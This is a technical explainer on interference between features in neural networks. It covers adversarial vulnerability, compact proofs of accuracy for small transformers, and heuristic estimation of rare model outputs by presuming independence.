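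However, overlap between class directions does not explain most of the vulnerability in Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers. With ten dimensions for ten classes, these overlaps were small, but attacks still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.1% to 13.8%. With two dimensions, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 11.5%. They point out that accuracy under ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, improved with width, so the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. Fragile patterns in the images or superposition in earlier layers could explain it.

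Gorton and Lewis found that attacks on ResNet-18 activated more sparse-autoencoder features than ordinary images did. In the last stage they studied, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 for a strong attack, but only to 128 for a simpler one. This is consistent with attacks that work through many overlaps between features. A more decisive experiment would change the overlaps in a real network without changing which features it uses, but they say they have no method for controlling superposition in real models.

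### Why a noise model gives no guarantee

In the random-code example, random changes of 0.004 to the other features move the readout by about 0.013, while matched changes move it by 1.0. A normal distribution fitted to the effects of the random changes would put the matched effect about 80 standard deviations from the mean and give it essentially no chance of occurring. The distribution is accurate for changes chosen independently of the weights, but an attacker chooses changes based on the weights, so collecting more ordinary inputs would not correct the estimate.

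The same difference appears in large image models. Stevinson and colleagues collected images that a vision transformer classified correctly before an adversarial attack and incorrectly after it. When they added random noise to the original images instead, the model still classified 98% of them correctly.

A failed attack does not guarantee that a network is robust. When Elhage and colleagues attacked networks with very sparse features, they had difficulty finding effective input changes by gradient descent because most ReLUs were inactive and passed back no gradient. Attacks calculated directly from the weights worked better.

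The Cauchy–Schwarz limit holds for every change of a given length. If an absent feature in the random code has a readout of 0 and the threshold is 0.6, a change to the feature values must have a length of at least about 0.18 to make the feature read as present. For a feature with its own dimension, the minimum length is 0.6. These guarantees cover only one readout. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit interference at each layer of a deeper network, so a bound must also limit how the resulting errors grow in later layers.

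## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

Even in a one-layer network, errors can grow as they pass through several weight matrices. Gross and colleagues proved accuracy guarantees for a transformer small enough to run on every possible input, so they could compare each guarantee with the network's true accuracy. They understood the network's main mechanism well, but their shortest proofs still lost most of their strength because of small leftover terms in the weights.

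### Finding the largest of four numbers

The input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the network has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The network has a single attention head, no other layers and a width of 32. Each number is a token with its own vector, so 64 token vectors share 32 dimensions (n = 64, d = 32) and have to overlap. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the total. Their average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

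The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each of the four tokens a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which makes its weight about 3.4 times as large relative to the others. For the input 10, 12, 5, 13, the weights would be about 76% for the 13, 22% for the 12, 2% for the 10 and almost nothing for the 5. The head then copies the tokens to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network outputs 13. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

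The rest of the network has little effect on accuracy. It includes a direct path from the last token to the output and other small terms that depend on the tokens' positions. With the position terms removed from the attention scores, average accuracy was 99.93%.

### What the noise is

In this work, the noise is whatever remains of the weight matrices after the researchers remove the part they understand. It is related to interference between features, but not the same. Some of it comes from overlaps between the 64 token vectors, but it may also contain mechanisms that nobody has noticed, or flaws that more training would remove. Some overlap also belongs to the part the researchers understand, since the token vectors all vary along a shared direction that encodes the size of the number, and the attention head uses this direction to score them.

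### Proof by worst-case ablation

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation. They replace the parts that the explanation treats as unimportant with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, then check whether the network still works. A proof has to use the worst possible values instead. If the answer is still right with these values, those parts cannot cause an error on that input. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

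Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The researchers run the calculation on one network's weights and measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations. The longest proof requires running the network on every input, while a proof that accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies, including brute force.

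The computation needed for their cubic proof grows like n³. The proof relies on the fact that the attention head outputs a weighted average of what the tokens contribute. The network is therefore right on an input if it is right on a set of simpler inputs, each made from the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number from the original. The proof checks these simpler inputs, assuming the worst order of tokens. It misses some inputs that the network gets right, because it rules out an input if the network fails on any of the simpler ones.

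The sub-cubic proofs are too short to cover every combination of three numbers. They require a minimum gap between the largest number and all the smaller ones, and count any input with a narrower gap as wrong. For the remaining inputs, they use the worst-case contribution from the smaller numbers. In the network the researchers examined most closely, the required gap was usually between 1 and 5, and about 6.9% of inputs were counted as wrong because their gap was too narrow.

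These proofs also have to bound some terms separately even when the terms depend on the same number. Suppose one term is y plus a small error and another is −y plus a small error, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always close to 0. But their separate minimums are about 0 and −10, so adding these gives a lower bound of about −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. Moving the shared part from one term to the other before taking the minimums removes this problem. A correction of this kind raised the average guarantee of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

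The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The operation counts are estimates, which the researchers rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a shortcut for the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with the shortest treatment of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |
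| Same, with the shortest treatment of the direct path too | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last proof scales best. The computation needed to check the attention scores and the direct path grows only like nd, in proportion to the number of weights. The total computation barely falls because the network is tiny and the researchers found no shortcut for the copying step, which still takes computation that grows like n²d. A guarantee of 28.3% accuracy is weak but still informative, since a network that always answered 63 would be right on about 6% of inputs.

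The explanation is more useful when brute force is impossible. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

These proofs go through the inputs group by group, so we also know which inputs they cover. An attacker who can choose any list of four numbers can cause an error only on inputs the proofs do not cover. The proofs do not protect against an attacker who changes the activations directly.

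### One large pattern and a small remainder

The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token it might attend to. The table is the product of four matrices. The outer two contain the token vectors, and the inner two are the head's query and key matrices, which determine how the vectors are compared.

A singular value decomposition splits a table into simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and assigns each pattern a size, called its singular value. The largest singular value of the attention table averaged about 7,800 across the networks, and the next was about 13. The pattern with the largest value is the mechanism described above. It is nearly the same whichever token comes last, and it rises steadily with the number attended to. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks in which this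 pattern was more dominant.

Multiplying out the four matrices shows that little else remains, but it takes about n²d operations, too many for a proof whose length should grow only with the number of weights. Gross and colleagues therefore decomposed each matrix separately and removed its largest one or two patterns. The entries of the four remainders were close to normally distributed, with no obvious structure.

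The proof then calculates every part of the attention table exactly except the product of the four remainders. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the relevant error is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this product. In the closely examined network, the true error was 1.85, about a quarter of the change in score from raising a number by 1 (about 7). Both figures are from before the network divides scores by √32 for the softmax. Dividing the 7 in this way gives the earlier figure of 1.24.

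The next table compares this value with the limits that cheaper calculations can prove.

| Calculation | Cost grows like | Limit on the error | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four remainders | n²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some and bound the rest | nd² | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | nd² | 43 | 6 |
| Add up absolute values through all four factors | nd | 97 | 14 |
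| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | nd | 2,732 | 390 |

The most compact proofs use the method that gives 97 here. With this limit, a proof can rule out that the head attends more to a smaller number than to the largest only if the largest exceeds it by about 14 or more. Every smaller number is that far below the largest in only about 40% of inputs. After the other losses, the most compact proof guaranteed 29.3% accuracy for this network.

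### Why norms multiply when the terms cancel

The Frobenius norm in the last row of the table is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms, but it can be much smaller.

For example, let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and let B have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both have a norm of 2. Multiplying four copies of A gives a matrix in which every entry is 8. Its norm is 16, the product of the four norms. Multiplying four copies of B gives a matrix with 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, which has a norm of about 5.7. Each entry in the product for A is a sum of positive terms, while many terms cancel in the product for B. A bound based only on the norms is 16 in both cases.

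Random matrices behave like B. Each entry in the product of two d-by-d matrices is a sum of d terms, and if their signs are random, the sum grows like √d instead of d. The norm of the product is therefore smaller than the product of the norms by a factor of about √d. Multiplying four matrices takes three multiplications, so the factor is (√2)³, or 2.8, for four copies of B, and (√32)³, or about 180, for random matrices of width 32.

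The four remainders came close to this. The product of their norms was about 1,930, while the norm of their product was about 12, a ratio of about 160. A proof that uses only the individual norms therefore gives a bound about 160 times larger than the actual norm. This ratio grows with the number of factors, and would be about 185,000 for eight random factors instead of four.

The largest singular value is a better measure because it accounts for signs within a matrix. It is 2 for A and about 1.4 for B. But multiplying the largest singular values still assumes that each factor's strongest output is in the direction to which the next factor responds most. For the four remainders, this gives a bound of about 30, whereas the largest singular value of their product is 7.6. Such loose bounds can make a proof nearly useless. When Gross and colleagues used only singular values to bound the remainder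 in the direct path, the sub-cubic proof covered an average of about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

As a possible example of cancellation that has no short explanation, the researchers cite the error correction in Hänni and colleagues' random networks.

### Replacing the remainder with random numbers

If the remainder is noise, replacing it with random numbers of the same size should make no difference. Gross and colleagues tested this in the network they examined closely. They replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values 100 times and measured the largest difference within a row of the product each time. When they drew the values from the actual entries, this difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Values from a normal distribution gave almost the same result.

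The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher than expected by chance, so the remainder has some structure even though each factor looks random. This structure increases the error, so training has not arranged these terms to cancel especially well.

The errors are largest when both the last token and the attended token are large numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. When the largest number is 60, the next largest is about 15 lower on average, but when the largest is 8, the next is only about 2 lower. Errors in the scores of large numbers are therefore less likely to change the answer, so training does less to remove them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

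Treating the remainder as random would underestimate the error by about 30% in this network. The shortest usable proof overestimates it by a factor of about 50. The random estimate is much closer, but a proof could not use it as an upper bound because it is too low. The test covers only one network and one measure of error.

Noise replacement can also show that an explanation is incomplete. The researchers found very preliminary evidence of this in other toy networks, particularly ones trained on modular addition. When they replaced the remainder with random noise, the results worsened steeply as they used explanations that gave more compact proofs, much as the proved bounds did. These explanations had probably left out structure that the networks needed. Only a narrow range of explanations seemed to leave a remainder that had no structure but that the researchers could not prove harmless.

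A weak bound alone does not show whether an explanation is incomplete. If random replacement leaves performance intact, the explanation may be adequate, and the difficulty is proving that the errors cancel. If performance collapses, the explanation is missing something.

### Rectangles under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59 and represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Earlier explanations of such networks described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute the outputs from the inputs.

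Yip and colleagues found that each neuron mainly uses one frequency and has a phase, or position on a circle. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly twice that of its input weights. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and the sum over neurons approximates the area under a curve. For numbers a and b, a candidate answer c and frequency f, the exact area is proportional to cos(f(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

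The curve's slope is never more than 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples it. Adding up these limits takes a single pass over the neurons and gives a limit on the error for every input. For four frequencies in the main network, Yip and colleagues proved error limits ranging from 48% to 70% of the average size of the correct value. The actual errors were 3% to 5%.

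Most of this gap comes from cancellation that the proof does not account for. The rectangles overestimate the area where they are too dense and underestimate it where they are too sparse, so errors in neighboring regions partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know why this happens but have no efficient way to calculate how much it helps, which a tight proof would also need.

The explanation itself holds for many networks. The researchers trained 151 and selected 100 whose neurons used matching input and output frequencies. In 82% of the cases they checked in these networks, all the measured errors were below 10%. The median proved error bound in those cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that ignores the explanation.

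### Guarantees near 100% or zero

A more complete explanation can give a much stronger result. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network is given two of these rearrangements and has to output the one equivalent to performing them in succession.

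The explanation assigns each neuron a role in a highly symmetric calculation. The proof uses this explanation to build an idealized network that performs the calculation exactly. Because of the symmetry, running the idealized network once is enough to establish its accuracy on all 14,400 inputs. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealized ones. The real network's answer to an input counts as correct if a difference of that size is too small to change it.

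The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For about half the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied, and others lacked some of the neurons that the calculation requires. Among the 55 networks without these deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

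An earlier explanation of the same networks correctly described which inputs each neuron responds to in the same way, but it didn't specify much about the weights. When Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network, because the worst-case difference from the idealized network was larger than the margin of the correct answer.

The successful proofs also avoid much of the compounding that Gross and colleagues encountered. The networks have one hidden layer, and merging consecutive weight matrices leaves only one set of weights into the neurons and one out of them, so the proofs don't have to bound a long product of separate remainders.

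*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to score explanations by accuracy and simplicity, two goals that conflict. These results support using a strong guarantee as evidence for an explanation. However, Wu and colleagues caution that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may rely on unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

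### Interference as the error term in a language model

The proofs so far required researchers to explain each network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from learned features, and in this method interference between features is explicitly part of the error. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. The proof follows these features through the model and limits the difference between the real activations and the reconstruction. If εₗ is the limit after layer l, then

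εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + the new error in layer l,

where Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If this factor were 2 in every layer, an early error would count 1,024 times as much after ten layers.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. The proof includes only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the effects of all the others as error. It uses the sizes of these effects but not their signs, so it cannot account for any cancellation. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. The method gives informative bounds for single layers of neurons, but its bound for the whole model is vacuous.

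The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. The largest feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% when they accepted a 20% higher reconstruction error. They also tested keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder.

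The language model was the same throughout, so the amount of interference depends partly on which features researchers use to describe the model. Part of the error in a proof may therefore come from a poor choice of features. But the penalty does not stop reconstructions from getting worse in later layers. Even with no features removed, they recovered over 90% of performance in the first layer and only 13% in the last.

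### Smaller claims and weaker guarantees

A proof can also cover fewer inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention for all inputs in a bounded neighborhood of a given one, for example that one head attends to the subject of a sentence and another to the verb. Its calculation uses the fact that attention weights within each head sum to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. But it assumes the worst case for each head separately, even though the same change to the input affects all of them. The bounds are therefore valid but looser than a joint calculation could give.

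Gross and colleagues list fine-tuning, sampling and heuristic arguments as possible ways to handle compounding errors in proofs about all inputs. Fine-tuning could bring a network closer to its explanation and shrink the remainder, but the proof would then apply to the altered network. Sampling could replace the worst-case limit with one that holds with high probability. A heuristic argument would rely on an estimate instead, such as the 1.31 from random matrices.

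## Estimating a network's behaviour by presuming independence

An estimate like the one from random matrices treats leftover terms as unrelated because nobody has found a relation between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) turn this assumption into a general rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we know the averages of two quantities, X and Y, but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of XY as the product of their averages. If someone later points out a specific dependence, we revise the estimate.

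### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

Number theorists already presume independence when they estimate how many pairs of primes up to N differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs. But a prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for divisibility by other primes partly offset this, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

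A dependence can also overturn an estimate. The same rule predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, although one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A less obvious case is the equation a³ + b³ = c³. Treating the cubes as independent gives a probability of 1 that it has a solution in positive whole numbers, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but it has none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Accounting for this lowers the estimated probability from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues stress that their probabilities allow for chance but not for unnoticed structure.

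They want to formalize this reasoning as a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts or rejects one argument at a time, a heuristic estimator has to combine conflicting arguments. They list several properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and a proof that a quantity is never negative should rule out negative estimates. In 2022, they knew of no estimator with all the listed properties.

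### Carrying means and covariances through a layer

The simplest candidate tracks only the mean of each quantity at each step of a calculation, so it misses even simple dependences between quantities. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal values, it estimates the mean of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) as 0 × 1 = 0. The true mean is 1, because both factors contain z₂. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of quantities varies together, which gives the right answer here.

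In a neural network, suppose the inputs to a layer have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. After multiplication by the weights W and addition of the biases b, the mean and covariance are

Wμ + b and WΣWᵀ.

This step is exact for any distribution, as it was for the linear readouts of the word autoencoder.

A ReLU's average output depends on the whole distribution of its input, so it has to be approximated. In an antipodal pair whose features are each present with probability 0.05, the reading x₁ − x₂ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Its mean after the ReLU is 0.0475. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.123, more than twice as much.

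Covariance propagation nevertheless presumes that the inputs to the ReLUs are jointly normal. For an input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean output is then

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at μ/σ and Φ is the area to the left of that point. If two inputs have means of zero and a small covariance c, their outputs have a covariance of about c/4, because each ReLU passes on changes in its input only half the time.

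Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show when the c/4 rule is safe. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of fully connected layers. In a random MLP of width d, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√d, so the terms that the rule leaves out are small in wide networks. But a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, is not small. For an input with variance 1, the rule gives an output variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances without the rule. When they removed this correction and a related one, their error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

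The outputs of the ReLUs are not normally distributed. The next layer adds up many of them, so its inputs are close to normal again if the weights are unrelated to the activations. Trained weights may not meet this condition.

Tracking every covariance in a large network takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore define an argument as a list of pairs whose covariances matter, and the estimator sets all the others to zero. In the one-layer language model described earlier, two paths carried nearly opposite information about position. Adding that pair to the list would correct a variance estimate that was about 20 times too high.

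However, an incomplete list can lead to impossible results, such as a negative variance. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a variance of 1, and the covariance is 0.9 for both X and Y and Y and Z. If the list omits the covariance of X and Z, the estimated variance of X − 2Y + Z is −1.2. Guessing 0.81 for the missing covariance gives a sensible 0.42, but Christiano and colleagues had no efficient way to fill in similar gaps for larger groups of quantities.

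### One missed correlation

Suppose 16 active features each add an interference term with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/32 to the readout of an absent feature. If every pair of terms has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is

16 × (1/32)² × (1 + 15ρ).

The table shows how often the sum would exceed 0.5 if it were normally distributed. The 0.5 threshold is halfway between the correct readings for an absent and a present feature.

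| Correlation between each pair | Standard deviation of the sum | Probability that the sum exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1/15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.063 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.00003 |
| 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

A correlation of 0.2 between the terms only doubles the standard deviation of their sum, but it makes the rare event about 700 times as likely. This correlation would be easy to miss, since each term would explain only 4% of the variance of any other. If the correlation is −1/15, the terms cancel exactly on every input.

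The large effect requires a common cause that links all 120 pairs, such as a topic that makes many features active together. If only one pair had a correlation of 0.2, the probability would rise by about 23%.

Testing random inputs can reveal a common cause with far fewer samples than it takes to observe the rare event. 10,000 samples are enough to measure the standard deviation of the sum to within about 1%, which easily distinguishes 0.125 from 0.25. If the terms are independent, the sum will probably never exceed 0.5 in those samples. But estimating the rare event's probability from the standard deviation requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution far from its center.

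This assumption can fail even if every correlation is zero. Suppose all 16 terms are five times as large as usual on 1% of inputs and slightly smaller on the rest, so that each still has an overall standard deviation of 1/32. If their signs are random, no two terms are correlated, but the sum exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.0021, nearly 70 times the estimate for independent normal terms.

### Rare outputs of language models

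*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which came from the Alignment Research Center like Christiano, Neyman and Xu's paper, tests the presumption of independence on rare events in language models. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a particular token would be the top prediction of transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight types of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

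They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times per input type. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Quadratic logit decomposition estimates how often a model outputs a target token by treating two parts of its activations as independent. The method records the activations just before the model's output and splits each into a part along a chosen direction and the remainder. It rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target token. A simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between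 the target token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton compared these methods with importance sampling, which samples more heavily from inputs that produce the target token and then corrects for that bias. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The normal fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

Importance sampling has to find an input that causes the event, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the output bits as independent and unbiased gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

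Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would not be available in a real application. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to treating uncorrelated parts as independent.

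One proposed method approaches the rare event in stages. It generates artificial activations, repeatedly keeps those closest to producing the target token, and multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the event's probability. This reduced the bias but made individual estimates more scattered. The method also assumes that the rescaled coordinates are independent, so it does not avoid the problem entirely. In tuning, distributions with heavier tails worked much better than normal distributions.

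Which method is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their own method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it usually overestimated. That bias is useful in a safety check, but the method isn't guaranteed to have it on another model.

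### Matching sampling at equal cost

Sampling is a strong alternative to heuristic arguments because it requires no knowledge of a network's structure. The average output over N random inputs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of one output divided by N. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a circuit output 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because the sampled outputs reflect every dependence in the circuit. They reply that sampling gives little information about events much rarer than 1 in N and does not explain why the circuit behaves as it does.

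In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* made sampling the standard for judging estimators. It conjectures that for every network, some estimator based on the network's structure can match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute. The estimator may use an explanation of the network whose length is at most roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

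The explanation could trivially satisfy this requirement by stating the answer. To prevent this, the conjecture fixes part of the input at random and requires the estimator to predict the average over the rest. The estimator must be accurate across many such averages, too many for the explanation to list.

Presuming independence can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event that requires several independent conditions. If three conditions each hold on one input in a million, the estimated probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring them separately takes a few million samples, while observing all three together would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always held together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

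Wu and colleagues have met the standard for wide MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method extends covariance propagation to cumulants, which also describe dependencies among three or more quantities. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, the method needs on the order of d/ε² operations, compared with d²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the method with ReLUs.

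In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked dependences among four quantities, although the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling again in wider networks. These comparisons count only arithmetic operations, but other steps take up most of the running time in the researchers' current code.

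The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a value in the last layer of a four-layer network exceeded a threshold, with compute equivalent to about 5,700 samples. The relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, 100 times lower than sampling could detect with the same compute. The method outperformed every alternative they tested until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower still.

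### From random weights to trained ones

These results are average errors over random networks, so the estimate for a particular network may still be inaccurate. Training also makes the weights depend on one another and on the data.

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a student network of width 8 to match a random teacher network of width 16. They adjusted the student to reduce the estimated average difference between the networks' outputs, rather than the difference measured on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may become less reliable as the student's weights stop being random.

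The researchers do not expect cumulant propagation to be enough even for a network with one very wide random hidden layer and a trained output layer. Random weights make dependences among many quantities small, so the method can leave them out. But some output weights make these dependences larger than those among a few quantities. Alignment Research Center was instead developing an estimator that uses a summary of the trained network's function. A second algorithm would learn this summary during training. In 2025, the center could still calculate the answer efficiently from the summary only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

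For deeper trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random part. They expect that finding the structured part will require access to the training process. An algorithm that followed training step by step could record each dependence as it formed, instead of searching for all of them in the finished weights. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this need not take much more computation than training, but nobody has demonstrated it for a large network.

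Even tiny trained networks are difficult to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a set of test problems consisting of recurrent networks and transformers that have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. By comparison, a single layer that stores 10,000 features in 1,024 dimensions has over 10 million weights.

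### Misleading arguments and rare inputs

A heuristic estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, and adding correct information can make it worse. Suppose that among the 120 pairs of interference terms, 60 have a correlation of 0.1 and 60 have −0.1. These effects cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is still 0.125. Accounting for only the positive correlations raises the estimated probability that the sum exceeds 0.5 about 40-fold, to 0.0012, while accounting for only the negative ones lowers it to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

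Christiano and colleagues show that even two opposing debaters would not always lead an estimator to the truth, because one side's arguments may be more efficient. They conclude that the estimator has to consider how the arguments were chosen. A safety estimate should therefore not rely on a list of dependences from a developer who benefits from a low estimate, unless the developer chose them by a fixed rule.

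Undiscovered structure may also matter most in the rare cases the estimate is meant to cover. If features are nearly independent on ordinary inputs but become active together on one input in a million, their average correlation hardly changes, yet those inputs may cause most of the failures. Parulekar and Liu found overestimates for the rarest tokens, which also shows that errors from presuming independence can grow in the tail.

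Sampling would probably miss those inputs too. One partial remedy is to test the estimator on events common enough to sample, then on progressively rarer ones. This can expose a dependence that the estimator missed if it also affects common events, but not if it appears only on the rarest inputs. Another remedy is to use a proven bound where one exists and the estimate only for the rest. Both make an estimate more credible for random inputs, but not for inputs an attacker chooses.

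### Why cancellation needs a short description

With a correlation of −1/15 between every pair, the 16 interference terms always add up to zero. An estimator that presumes independence instead gives their sum a standard deviation of 0.125. Listing the correlations for 60 of the 120 pairs lowers this estimate only to 0.088, and listing 108 lowers it to 0.040. The estimate reaches zero only when all 120 are listed. A single equation stating that the terms sum to zero gives the same result without the list.

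The difference matters more in a large network. If cancellation there depends on groups of three or more features, processing a full list of these groups would take far longer than running the network on many samples. The estimator needs a rule that covers many combinations at once. For example, one formula gives the covariances of all 66 pairs of artificial months with the cosine pattern.

A description can count as short here even if no person could read it, because *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation about as long as the list of weights, in a formal language that only the estimator has to be able to process. The estimator can therefore use cancellation that is far too complicated to explain to a person. But the description has to show what the cancellation does to the output. The weights alone already determine the answer, and an estimator that could only use them by running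 the network on one input after another would have no advantage over sampling.

Some cancellation may have no structural reason. Training might in effect try many nearly random arrangements and keep one in which the interference happens to cancel. The explanation could then state only that training selected this arrangement and how much cancellation resulted. *Competing with sampling* accepts such statements even if the estimator cannot check them, because the algorithm that writes the explanation has followed the training process. The reliability of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of those statements.

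Missing a cancellation usually makes the estimated interference too high, which wastes capacity or raises a false alarm. The estimate is too low when it misses a common cause that makes the terms add up. In the 16-term example, the estimated failure rate would be one input in 32,000 when the true rate is one in 44.
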